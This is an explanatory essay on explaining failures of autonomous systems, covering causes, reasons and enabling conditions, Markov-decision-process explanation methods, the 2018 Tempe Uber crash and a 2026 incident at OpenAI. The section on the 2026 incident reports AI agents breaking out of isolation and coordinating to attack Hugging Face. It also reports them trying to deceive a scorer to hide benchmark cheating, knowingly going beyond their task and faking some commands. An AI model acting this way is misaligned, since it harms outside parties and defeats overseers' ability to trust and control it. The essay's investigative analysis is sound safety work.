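Planted cues are also unlike most causes of a model's behaviour, which nobody knows in advance. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to find odd responses to ordinary prompts, then edit the prompts until it found what caused them. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

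The researchers then tested whether tools that read a model's activations help predict the effects of such edits. None of the three tools they tried predicted them better than reading the conversation alone. The tools often detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. The test excluded methods that change activations, so it doesn't count against interventions like Hornischer and Leitgeb's. The results suggest that knowing what a network represents is not enough to know why it acted.

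Karvonen and colleagues had more success training models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour than training them to explain that behaviour in their own words, which gave mixed results. The improvement in prediction carried over to a planted-cue test that was not part of the training. The researchers acknowledge that anyone who can rerun the model can try an edit instead of asking for a prediction. Such an investigator can use the model's stated reason to choose which edit to try first.

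## What changes when the decision was made under uncertainty?

When a system acts on a probability, people can know exactly why it chose as it did and still not know whether the choice was a mistake. In the car case, "continuing had an expected cost of 1, and braking cost 2" is a faithful explanation. Whether the car should have continued depends on whether 0.001 was a good estimate, and one collision isn't enough to tell.

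Uncertainty can enter at four points:

- what the system believes about the world, such as the probability that the object is a person
- what its action will bring about, such as whether the brakes will stop the car in time
- the choice itself, if the system selects actions partly at random
- the explanation, if an investigator is only fairly confident that the packages lowered the score

*Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* (Cox, 2021) similarly separates beliefs, effects and random choices. Cox argues that research on explainable AI has mostly dealt with what systems conclude from observations. Explaining a decision also requires the available options, the preferences among outcomes and the expected effects of each action.

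Uncertainty about an action's effects can change the car's threshold for braking. Suppose hard braking stops the car in time in only half of cases. Continuing still has an expected cost of 1,000 × *p*, but braking costs 2 + 500 × *p*, so the car brakes only when *p* is above 0.004. With a score of 0.003, the car would have braked and saved the pedestrian in the original example, but here it continues. The cost of 2 could itself be an average, such as a 1% chance of a rear-end collision that costs 200.

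### Good decisions with bad outcomes

If people are present in 2% of the dusk scenes that receive a score of 0.001, the score was too low, and continuing has an expected loss of 20. The table compares 1,000 of these dusk scenes with 1,000 scenes in which the score is right.

| | People present in 0.1% of scenes | People present in 2% of scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a person | 1 | 20 |
| Total cost of always continuing | 1,000 | 20,000 |
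| Total cost of always braking | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Better choice | Continue | Brake |

The reason explanation is the same in both columns and accurate in both, because the car did compare 1 with 2. But in the second column, the car's belief was wrong by a factor of 20.

The outcome doesn't reliably show which column the car was in. If people are present in 2% of the scenes, continuing is a bad decision that ends well 98% of the time. If they are present in 0.1%, continuing is reasonable, but the car still hits someone once in 1,000 scenes. Braking can also turn out badly if the object is an empty carton and the car behind doesn't stop.

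Suppose a classifier puts the chance of hitting someone in a certain kind of scene at 0.1%. A collision would be 20 times as likely if the true rate were 2%, so a collision is some evidence that the score was too low. But a fleet that passed through a million such scenes would hit about 1,000 people even if the classifier were perfectly calibrated. Investigators therefore also need to count the scenes in which nothing happened, which they can do only if the manufacturer kept records of them.

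A calibration check also needs to use scenes like the one in which the car made its decision. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 0.001 to 100,000 objects seen at all times of day, and 100 of them are people, so it is well calibrated for that score. But if 1,000 of the objects appeared at dusk and 20 of those were people, the score was far too low at dusk and slightly too high the rest of the time. The manufacturer could truthfully say that its classifier was well calibrated even though the car should have braked.

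### Does an explanation have to make the event likely?

Even at the higher rate, a collision was unlikely in any one scene. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, distinguished explanations that entail an event from inductive ones, which only make it probable. In one of his examples, a man recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection because he was given penicillin, which almost always works. Hempel required the probability to be high, so that one could still expect the event.

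Salmon replied in *Statistical Explanation* (1971) that a high probability isn't enough to explain an event. Almost all colds clear up within a week of taking vitamin C, but they clear up just as often without it, so the vitamin C doesn't explain the recovery. Jones's birth control pills fail to explain why he isn't pregnant for the same reason. For Salmon, a factor matters if it changes the probability of the event, even if the resulting probability is low.

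In the dusk scenes, continuing raises the probability of a collision from 0 to 0.02. That makes continuing relevant on Salmon's account, but 0.02 is too low to meet Hempel's requirement. If the explanation adds that the object was a person, the collision becomes certain and the explanation meets Hempel's requirement too. The difference between the two accounts therefore matters most when no such fact is available.

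Salmon's position suits accident investigation better. If a design flaw raises the risk of a crash from one in a million to one in ten thousand, an account that couldn't mention the flaw would be of little use. But critics point out that Salmon's view lets an explanation cite something that made the event less likely. Suppose a car with a backup brake that usually works hits someone anyway. The brake changed the probability of a collision, but nobody would say the collision happened because the car had a backup brake. Investigators can avoid this result by saying whether each factor raised or lowered the probability.

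Salmon (1977) later suggested that Hempel might not need to require strong support. If a statistical explanation only states how strongly the facts support the event, instead of arguing that the event happened, it can still succeed when that support is weak.

### Explaining a random choice

Language models usually pick each word by sampling from a set of probabilities, and some planners pick their actions in the same way. Imagine a version of the car that chooses at random but favours the cheaper action:

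*P*(continue) = 1 / (1 + e^(*C* − *B*))

Here *C* is the expected cost of continuing and *B* is the cost of braking.

| Scene | *C* | *B* | Probability of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages, car close behind | 1 | 2 | 73% |
| Packages, no car close behind | 1 | 0.2 | 31% |
| No packages, car close behind | 600 | 2 | Almost 0 |

Suppose the car continues in the first scene. The costs explain why it had a 73% chance of continuing and a 27% chance of braking. But an investigator would have cited the same costs if it had braked, so they don't explain why it continued rather than braked on this occasion.

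The draw may also have an explanation. Most software computes its "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who has the seed and the code can work out what the car will do. Salmon (1974), in *Comments on 'Hempel's ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa*, discusses the idea that people need statistical explanations only because they are ignorant. Laplace's demon, an imaginary being who knows every law of nature and the initial conditions, could deduce every event instead. An engineer with the code and a saved seed can likewise deduce this one choice. The engineer can replay the accident exactly, but changing the seed would not fix the problem, since it would only move the bad draws to other evenings.

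Knowing the draw can also show whether another factor mattered. Suppose the car draws a number between 0 and 1 and continues if the number is below the probability in the table. With a draw of 0.5, it continues if another car is close behind and brakes otherwise, so the car behind makes the difference. With a draw of 0.2, it continues either way. If it continued with another car close behind and nobody recorded the draw, the probability that the car behind made the difference is (0.73 − 0.31) ÷ 0.73, or about 58%.

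*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) applies this idea to chance events in the world. It represents chance by noise variables in a structural causal model and infers their probable values from what happened. One can then ask what a different action would have led to with the same luck. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (2023) uses a similar model for systems whose states are continuous measurements. The probabilities alone don't determine the answers, because a car that drew again whenever the scene changed would have the same percentages in the table. Engineers can read the code to see how their software uses its draws, but for chance events in the world they have to make an assumption.

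Random choices also make explanations harder to test. Suppose an AI agent deletes a folder of photographs in six of ten runs when its records wrongly list them as duplicates, and in three of ten runs after an investigator corrects the records. The deletion rate was twice as high with the false entry, but with nine deletions in 20 runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction nearly one time in five. Deletions in 60 of 100 runs against 30 of 100 would be convincing evidence that the entry had an effect.

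For safety, explaining the distribution is usually more useful, because designers can change it. If the imaginary car multiplied the difference in cost by 10 before choosing, its chance of continuing in the first scene would rise from 73% to more than 99.99%. Designers therefore decide how much randomness to allow, and a full explanation of the car's behaviour should include that decision.

### Markov decision processes

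Many systems make a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, by Baier, Keane and colleagues, points out that explaining these decisions raises problems that explaining single decisions doesn't. One obvious problem is that a system may take an action for its effect several steps later.

Engineers often represent such problems as a Markov decision process, which consists of:

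- a set of states the world can be in, each described by features such as position and speed
- a set of actions
- transition probabilities *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*
- rewards *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), which can be negative
- the probability of starting in each state
- a discount factor γ, from 0 up to but not including 1, which makes later rewards count for less

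The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the system can expect from there if it acts as well as possible:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) × [*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ*V*(*s′*)]

The sum covers every possible next state, and the best policy picks the action with the highest total. The current state is known, and only the effects of actions are uncertain. The car case fits this form if we make the score part of the state and treat hitting a person as a possible result of continuing, with a transition probability of 0.001. The partially observable Markov decision process extends this form to represent uncertainty about the current state directly.

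*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) turns a Markov decision process into two structural causal models. The first keeps the policy fixed and changes features of the current state to see whether the system would have chosen a different action. The second keeps the state fixed, changes rewards, transition probabilities or values, and recomputes the choice. The first model gives explanations of the form "I did this because of the situation I was in", and the second gives explanations of the form "I did this because of how the world works or what I was after".

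Their algorithm, MeanRESP, scores how much responsibility a set of variables has for an action:

1. Choose the variables to test, such as the system's location.
2. Choose other variables to change at the same time, starting with none and gradually adding more. Use only changes that leave the action the same.
3. With those changes in place, try other values for the tested variables and record how often the action changes.
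4. Average the results, and divide by one plus the number of other variables changed.

A score above zero means that the tested variables are a cause under an earlier version of Halpern and Pearl's definition. Trying every combination quickly becomes too slow, so a faster method tests a random sample of them. This method can miss causes but never produces false ones. For a cause with a score of 0.05, the expected chance of missing it after 50 samples is at most 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

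In one test case, a robot moves on a grid with four goals worth 80, −50, −40 and 100. At one junction it goes left, and this move gets several explanations. Going left leads to one cell with 60% probability and another with 40%, while going right leads to one cell with 1% probability and another with 99%.

| What the explanation cites | What caused the robot to go left | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
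| Rewards | The −40 for the third goal | 0.55 |
| | The 80 for the first goal | 0.30 |
| Transitions | The 1% chance after going right | 0.66 |
| | The 60% chance after going left | 0.56 |
| Values of future states | The paths that lead to the first goal | Not scored |

The last row is surprising because going left was most likely to take the robot to the second goal, but the first goal contributed most to the expected value of the move. Someone who watched the robot arrive at the second goal could easily misunderstand what it had been aiming for.

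In another version, the robot earned a small reward for each repair. The −40 was the only reward that counted as a cause, because the robot planned to keep visiting a repair station and never reach the first goal. Nashed and colleagues present this as a way to detect a badly specified objective. Engineers can use this kind of reason explanation to find what to fix, which here was the reward, since the robot was working correctly.

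All of these are causal explanations, but those that cite rewards, transitions and values also give the robot's reasons, because the planner used them to compare its options. A neural network that has only learned which action to take doesn't expose its rewards, transitions or values, so Nashed and colleagues can explain its decisions only by citing the current state. *Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents an alternative for driving, which samples alternative worlds from any model that can predict future states and uses the results to rank the causes of a decision.

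Nashed and colleagues say that their method explains why a system chose an action, but not why the action led to its outcome. It could explain why the car continued, but not why the one-in-a-thousand outcome occurred.

Their results also depend on the definition of cause. In four test environments, including simulated highway driving, they compared two versions of the definition with a method based on the same game theory as SHAP. The lists of top causes differed by roughly 10–20% on average, a disagreement that an investigator who ran only one method would not see.

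### What people made of the explanations

Nashed and colleagues tested the explanations on people in two studies. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed and Goldman, 2022) had already reported the first, in which 189 people watched three clips of a simulated car on a highway. After each clip, they ranked seven explanations by how well each would help someone understand the car. Four explanations came from the causal method and three from earlier methods that use rules of thumb.

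For states, rewards and transitions, people preferred the causal explanation to the alternative. They most liked explanations that cited current or future states. In one case, the rule-of-thumb explanation for a move to the right lane was only that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that the car was two seconds from a collision and that the right lane was empty. That is plainly better, but also longer and more detailed, so the ranking doesn't show that people valued the causal analysis itself.

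In the second study, about half of the roughly 200 participants imagined being passengers, and the rest imagined being drivers who could take over. The two groups rated explanations about future states differently but showed no clear difference for the other types. Ratings of trust and understanding had a correlation of 0.68. The ratings were self-reports about simple animations, and the study did not test whether participants trusted the car more only when that trust was warranted.

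### Conditions that leave a risk open

Many safeguards make harm less likely but don't rule it out, so their absence isn't strictly an enabling condition. It can still account for most of the risk. If a backup brake worked 95% of the time, fitting it would reduce the expected collisions in the 1,000 dusk scenes from 20 to 1. As with causes, it helps to report how much each standing condition adds to the probability of harm.

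Sensor limits and bad calibration leave a risk open in different ways. Suppose the cameras can't tell a half-hidden person from a pile of boxes at dusk. A recalibrated classifier would correctly give all 1,000 objects a probability of 0.02, and the car would brake every time, at a total cost of 2,000. If a thermal camera could always tell the difference, the car would brake only for the 20 people, at a total cost of 40. Decision analysts call this saving of 1.96 per scene the value of information. Recalibrating the score would therefore have prevented the collision, but only a better sensor would also prevent the 980 unnecessary stops.

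Operating rules can allow some risk even when the system works as intended. A perfectly calibrated car with a risk threshold of 0.002 could hit up to two people in every 1,000 scenes without breaking its rule. After each collision, it would be true that the car acted within its limits, so an investigator should then ask who set those limits and how many scenes they expected the fleet to encounter.

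Whoever builds the causal model can leave such conditions out. In Nashed and colleagues' method, a manufacturer could do this by treating its cameras or its speed limit at dusk as part of the fixed "context", a set of variables that the explanations never cite as causes.

### When the reasons do not settle the choice

So far, the better action has been the one with the lower expected cost. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that reasons don't always make one option best. In an example he takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone has to choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, but they aren't equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would decide the choice, and it often wouldn't.

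Kozlovski addresses the framework of meaningful human control, which requires autonomous systems to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. He argues that such a system needs some way to handle cases those reasons don't settle. Considering only normative reasons doesn't help, because good reasons can also fail to settle a choice. He describes two responses without choosing between them. One is to adopt a more precise standard, even if the choice of standard is arbitrary. The other, from the philosopher Ruth Chang, is for the agent to commit itself to an option and so create a new reason for it.

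The car's designers did something like the first when they set the cost of striking a person at 1,000 and the cost of braking at 2. When costs are on a single scale, one option nearly always scores better, even where thoughtful people would disagree about the weights. Suppose that any cost from 200 to 10,000 for striking a person would be defensible. At a probability of 0.001, the expected cost of continuing then ranges from 0.2 to 10, so some defensible weights favour continuing and others favour braking. An honest explanation of the decision would include the fact that the designers' choice of weights settled it.

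At the true rate of 2%, the expected loss from continuing is between 4 and 200, and braking is better throughout that range. With a well-calibrated score, the car would therefore have braked under any weighting in that range of a pedestrian's life against a rear-end collision.

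## What did investigators have to explain after real failures?

The car case gives the score and the costs at the start. Investigators of a real failure have to recover such facts from logs, video and interviews, then decide which to call the cause. They did this after a fatal collision in 2018 and a break-in by AI agents in 2026, and in both cases some findings are hard to classify as causes, reasons or enabling conditions.

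### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

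The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Standing still, or travelling along the next lane |
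| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the car plans to slow gently |

The changing labels mattered because the software used an object's past positions to predict its movement, but discarded them whenever the label changed. Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, yet the software treated her as a new object after each change. It assumed that unknown objects were standing still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. The NTSB adds that the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

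When the software finally recognised an emergency, two rules kept it from braking hard. One made it wait for a second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It didn't alert her during the wait. The other let it brake up to its limit only if that would avoid the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently.

Uber said it had introduced the wait because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. In the car case, the planner itself compares the drawbacks of braking with the risk of hitting someone. In Tempe, the designers had made a similar trade-off in advance and the software only followed their rule, so the worry about false alarms was the designers' reason rather than the car's.

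In the last four seconds, the car slowed from about 45 to 40 miles per hour for a right turn it had already planned. Someone looking for a cause in the speed log could easily mistake this for a reaction to Herzberg.

### What the board named as the cause

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, and attributed that failure to her phone, which distracted her throughout the trip. Phone records show that she was streaming a television show. Video from inside the car shows her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including most of the six seconds before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction in the preceding 19 minutes.

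The board also listed contributing factors:

- Uber assessed safety risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The board traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture.
- Herzberg, who was impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk.
- Arizona's transportation department did not oversee the testing of automated vehicles sufficiently.

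Fortune (2019) reports that Uber's self-driving unit had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan, and that less than five months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB found that Uber could have checked its operators' behaviour on video but rarely did.

The statement of probable cause doesn't mention the software's failure to recognise Herzberg. The board assumed that a system under development would sometimes fail, so safety depended on the precautions around it. Given that assumption, the unusual fact was that the operator wasn't watching.

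Comparing the crash with an earlier pass along the same stretch of road gives a different explanation. About 23 minutes before the crash, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, and nothing happened. Her inattention was much the same on both passes, but on the second, Herzberg was in the road and the software could not predict where she was going.

| Finding | Kind | Why someone might sort it differently |
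|---|---|---|
| The software discarded Herzberg's past positions | Causal | It did this on every trip, so it is a standing condition in a comparison of trips |
| The software predicted that she would stay out of the car's path | Reason | It is also a cause, and calling it a reason assumes that software can have reasons |
| The operator was looking down | Causal | She was there as a safeguard, so her inattention resembles the missing backup brake |
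| Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking | Enabling condition | Somebody chose to remove a protection that this model normally has |
| Uber used one operator and rarely checked on her | Enabling condition | Closer supervision might have changed her behaviour, which would make this a cause of her inattention |
| Arizona allowed testing without a safety review | Enabling condition | A state that has a duty to review tests and doesn't do so may seem to have caused the result |

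The NTSB's terms do not match these kinds of explanation. Its probable cause is arguably a missing safeguard, and its contributing factors include both an event, Herzberg's crossing, and standing conditions. This mismatch is less serious because the board investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign blame. But a reader who sees only the probable-cause sentence could conclude that the remedy is to find better operators.

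### Testing each factor

Why-Because Analysis is a method that makes these judgements easier to check. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin set out the reasoning behind it in a 1996 research report. An analyst works backwards from the accident:

1. Ask why the accident happened, and list the events and conditions that answer the question.
2. Apply the but-for test to each one, keeping the imagined circumstances otherwise as close as possible to the real ones.
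3. Check that the factors together were enough to bring the accident about, or at least to make it much more likely.
4. Ask why each factor was present, and continue until there is a reasonable place to stop.

Every link in the resulting graph has passed a but-for test. The method doesn't require the analyst to choose one main cause.

The test is more informative when each causal step is small. Ladkin originally wrote that the X-31, an experimental aircraft, went out of control because ice had formed on the tube that measures airspeed. Andy Fuller, an engineer, suggested splitting this into two links: the ice caused the loss of accurate airspeed data, and that loss caused the loss of control. Only the first link holds for most aircraft. A pilot can control a light plane such as a Piper Archer without airspeed data, but the X-31 depended on it. The longer chain therefore shows a weakness in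 the design as well as a problem with ice.

The table applies the but-for test to the Tempe collision.

| Change | Would the car still have hit Herzberg? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's revised software is driving | Probably not | Uber told the NTSB that it would have identified her and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact |
| The Volvo's emergency braking is on | Probably not | Volvo's simulation avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations |
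| The operator is watching the road | Probably not, or less hard | The NTSB judged that she would likely have had time to react |
| The software doesn't wait a second | Probably | Avoiding her already required harder braking than the software could use |
| A second operator is in the car | Unknown | Nobody tested this |

Uber changed several parts of its software, so its result doesn't show which change would have saved Herzberg. Volvo simulated its own product and assumed the sensors worked ideally. In the three variations that still ended in a collision, though, the impact speed fell below 10 miles per hour.

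Removing the one-second wait would probably not have prevented the collision, even though the wait sounds plainly wrong. The collision was no longer avoidable within the software's limits, so the other rule would still have stopped the car from braking hard. Removing both rules would have reduced the speed of impact. Whether the rules count as causes therefore depends on whether we are explaining the collision or its severity. Ladkin quotes a US Air Force definition that covers both, counting anything as a cause if correcting it would "prevent the mishap or mitigate damages or injuries".

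Uber switched off the Volvo's braking system because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no way to decide between conflicting commands. These problems were not permanent. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo system available while Uber's software was driving.

A causal chain can fail the counterfactual test even when each of its links passes. In Ladkin's example, an overweight man loses weight by running a marathon in the heat, and losing weight normally improves health, but the run may not improve his because it dehydrates him. Similarly, weak supervision may have led to the operator's distraction, and her distraction may have led to the collision, but an investigator still has to ask whether better supervision would have prevented the collision.

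Ladkin regards a pilot's decision to push the throttle as a reason, not an ordinary physical cause, because the pilot could have made the decision and then not acted on it. Davidson would have called it both. In practice, a chain of answers to "why?" can include both reasons and causes, so an analyst can trace the collision back through the braking rules to Uber's worry about false alarms.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

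In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. AI agents in the test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research examine the records at the company for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

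Each agent was supposed to solve its task by exploiting one specified weakness. The test's developers estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the target programs. Within hours, agents on the board had found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the automatic scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating. They wanted to know how the scorer worked so they could deceive it. OpenAI's scorer didn't read their records, so they could have handed in the answers. If agents can have motivating reasons, theirs included a false belief, like Alice's about her allergy.

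To find out why agents joined the attack, METR analysed the written reasoning of 100 that did so during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it.
- 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts.
- 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials.
- 25 had an assignment from another agent.
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

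Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or records for about 30.

The public account of the motive changed as evidence came in. According to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were trying to obtain solutions, whereas the August reports described an attempt to hide cheating. In its technical report, OpenAI still says that the agents were pursuing the goal of solving their tasks. These accounts are partly compatible, because an agent can try to understand the scorer in order to pass the test. But they suggest different fixes, since hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that already have the answers and are trying to get them accepted.

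The agents' reasoning also shows that many knew the attack was outside their task. One noted this and continued anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another considered the attack malicious and so avoided it. Stating the limits more clearly might have made little difference to agents like the first, because they had already recognised the limit and given it too little weight.

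### How certain are the motives?

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so it relied on AI agents to read them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they sometimes interpreted the transcripts too charitably. The investigators did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully. They also note that wanting solutions and wanting to understand the scorer were often hard to tell apart.

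Even if the investigators read the transcripts correctly, they would learn only what the agents wrote, which may not reflect why they acted. The agents also faked some of the commands in at least 7% of the transcripts, although the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests. The best check would be to tell agents in a secure copy of the test that nobody would read their records, and see whether they still tried to attack. The investigators could not do this with the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut it down.

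The agents' behavior partly supports the inference. They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and some risked failing their own tasks to learn more about it. One agent that coordinated much of this work hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. When others found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its transcript ended soon afterwards and it may have just run out of time. Curiosity about the scorer was probably widespread, but the split between 60 and 30 is only a rough estimate.

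### What made the break-in possible

OpenAI's report is the main source for the standing conditions. The company had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure what the models could do without them. It had also given many agents the same credentials for an internal service that supplied software packages, and agents had been using that service to leave one another notes since May. An internal team noticed some of this activity that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an earlier run of the test, but the on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, OpenAI detected the suspicious activity that led it to discover the break-in.

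| Finding | Kind | Why someone might sort it differently |
|---|---|---|
| Agents wanted to learn about the scorer | Reason | The evidence is mostly what they wrote |
| Some tasks were impossible | Causal | This was a fixed feature of the test, so it is an enabling condition in a comparison of runs |
| Agents could leave one another messages | Enabling condition | Messages also recruited agents to the attack, which makes them causes |
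| OpenAI had switched off its product safeguards | Enabling condition | The company did this deliberately |
| Staff did not stop the June run | Enabling condition | Responding to alerts was their job, and the NTSB named a similar failure as the probable cause in Tempe |

Having an impossible task was probably not enough by itself to make an agent use the message board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so if it spread the tasks evenly, several thousand had impossible ones, but only 1,200 agents used the board.

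Under the but-for test, stopping the run flagged by the June alert might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, fixed the weakness it had found and restarted the tests two days later, but the agents then found another way out. Recognising what the messages meant might have made more difference. OpenAI says its leaders responsible for incidents were not aware of the messages' significance at that time.

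OpenAI also says that its product safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR thinks that one of them, a set of filters for hacking, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but assessing this was outside the scope it had agreed with the company. That scope also excluded how training had made the agents willing to attack, although The Decoder reports that METR had called in July for investigations to cover both the motives behind misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. In its August investigation, METR therefore gave a fairly detailed account of the agents' reasons but left much of the causal explanation to OpenAI.

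### What lawyers need to know

A US statute bars parties from using the NTSB's report as evidence in a civil claim for damages over the accident. Lawyers therefore have to establish the facts another way, and they need to prove different things from those the NTSB investigates. *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers*, by Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, considers tort cases, in which someone seeks compensation for harm. Its conclusions are based on the legal requirements for such claims, not on a survey of lawyers.

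Someone suing a producer generally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Someone suing a user usually has to prove that the user was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. A log of the decision may help with causation, but it doesn't show whether the design fell short of what the law requires. Buiten and colleagues list further information that courts may need:

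- how the producer developed and tested the system, including its risk assessments
- how often the whole fleet fails, and in what conditions
- what the producer told users and regulators about the system
- whether the system told the user to intervene, and whether the user could do so

Explanations of what the system told people have been called "second-order" explanations. In the Tempe crash, these would include that the car didn't alert the operator when the emergency began, and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. The late alert doesn't excuse her for watching a television show, but it bears on how much Uber could reasonably expect from her.

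Failure conditions matter because one accident may not reveal a defect. In the car case, a claimant with only the log of her own accident would see a low score and a sum. With the fleet's records, which are invented for this example, she could show that the car failed in every encounter involving both packages and a following car, and ask when the manufacturer found out.

Buiten and colleagues also think that courts should not accept the defence "It's Artificial Intelligence, so we don't know" from producers. A producer that can't explain a particular decision should at least explain what it did to anticipate and limit unpredictable behaviour. They add that it may sometimes be enough for a court to know whether the producer tested the system for the conditions in which it was used and marketed it responsibly, without knowing exactly what happened inside the system. For a car that drives at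 dusk, that would include whether anyone had tested the classifier on people carrying packages.

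## Does an explanation that serves safety need all three kinds?

Whether people need causes, reasons and enabling conditions together depends on what they want the explanation for. An engineer who only wants to repeat an accident on a test track doesn't need to know how the designers set the planner to weigh different outcomes, but a court deciding who should pay for the accident might.

### What each task needs

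| Task | What would be enough in the car case | What the answer can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the failure | The packages and the following car (causal) | The score and the costs |
| Preventing the collision | The missing backup brake (enabling condition) | Why the car chose to continue |
| Correcting the car's beliefs or values | The score and the costs (reason), and what lowered the score (causal) | The missing backup brake |
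| Deciding whether the fleet may operate | How often the cars hit people at dusk, and what safeguards they have (enabling conditions) | Perhaps any account of a single decision |
| Assigning responsibility | Usually all of the above, and who was behind each | Very little |

A test team needs only a sufficient explanation to repeat the accident, because the car will make the same decision whether or not anyone understands it. A manufacturer can also prevent accidents without knowing the car's reasons, for example by fitting backup brakes. However, its cars will keep failing to brake for pedestrians on their own, so the backup brakes will have to work every time.

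Correcting the mistake requires both a reason explanation and a causal explanation. The reason explanation gives the score and the costs, so engineers can check each of them. If they find that the score was too low, they still need the causal explanation to learn that they should add images of people with packages to the training data.

Assigning responsibility usually requires the most explanation, because different people, perhaps at different companies, may have trained the classifier, chosen the costs and left out the backup brake. A court that knows only that the packages lowered the score can't tell which of these people made a choice that mattered.

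So an explanation can serve safety without including all three kinds. An accident investigation is more likely to need them all, because its findings go to people with different tasks, and an answer that is enough for one task can lead someone with another task to make the wrong repair.

### A second car

Suppose again that people are present in 2% of dusk scenes like the one in the car case, so the first car's score was far too low. A second car comes down the same road. Its classifier gives the correct probability, 0.02, but its designers have set the penalty for striking a person at only 50.

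| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of a person | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Cost of striking a person | 1,000 | 50 |
| Expected cost of continuing | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of braking | 2 | 2 |
| Decision | Continue | Continue |
| Decision without the packages | Brake (600 against 2) | Brake (30 against 2) |
| Decision without the following car | Brake (1 against 0.2) | Brake (1 against 0.2) |

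Both cars also brake when neither the packages nor the following car is present. Investigators who changed only what was on the road would therefore get the same results for both cars and give the same causal explanation of both decisions.

The two cars need different repairs, though. The first needs better estimates. The second car's estimate was already right, so retraining its classifier would achieve nothing, and the value the car assigns to a pedestrian's life has to change instead.

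In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Elanor Taylor (2023) describes a similar problem, in which a bank's system turns down a mortgage applicant because she has no long-term loan history. The bank may count loan history because it shows whether people borrow responsibly, or only because it correlates with wealth. The missing history makes the difference either way, but the second ground is arguably less fair and could entrench inequality. An applicant who is told only about her loan history can't tell which ground the bank used.

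A third car differs from the first only in an enabling condition. It gives the same score, uses the same costs and makes the same choice, but it has the 95% reliable backup brake from the earlier example, so it would hit about 1 person per 1,000 dusk scenes instead of 20. A regulator who read only the planners' logs could not detect this difference, because the logs are identical.

### Could causal tests do all the work?

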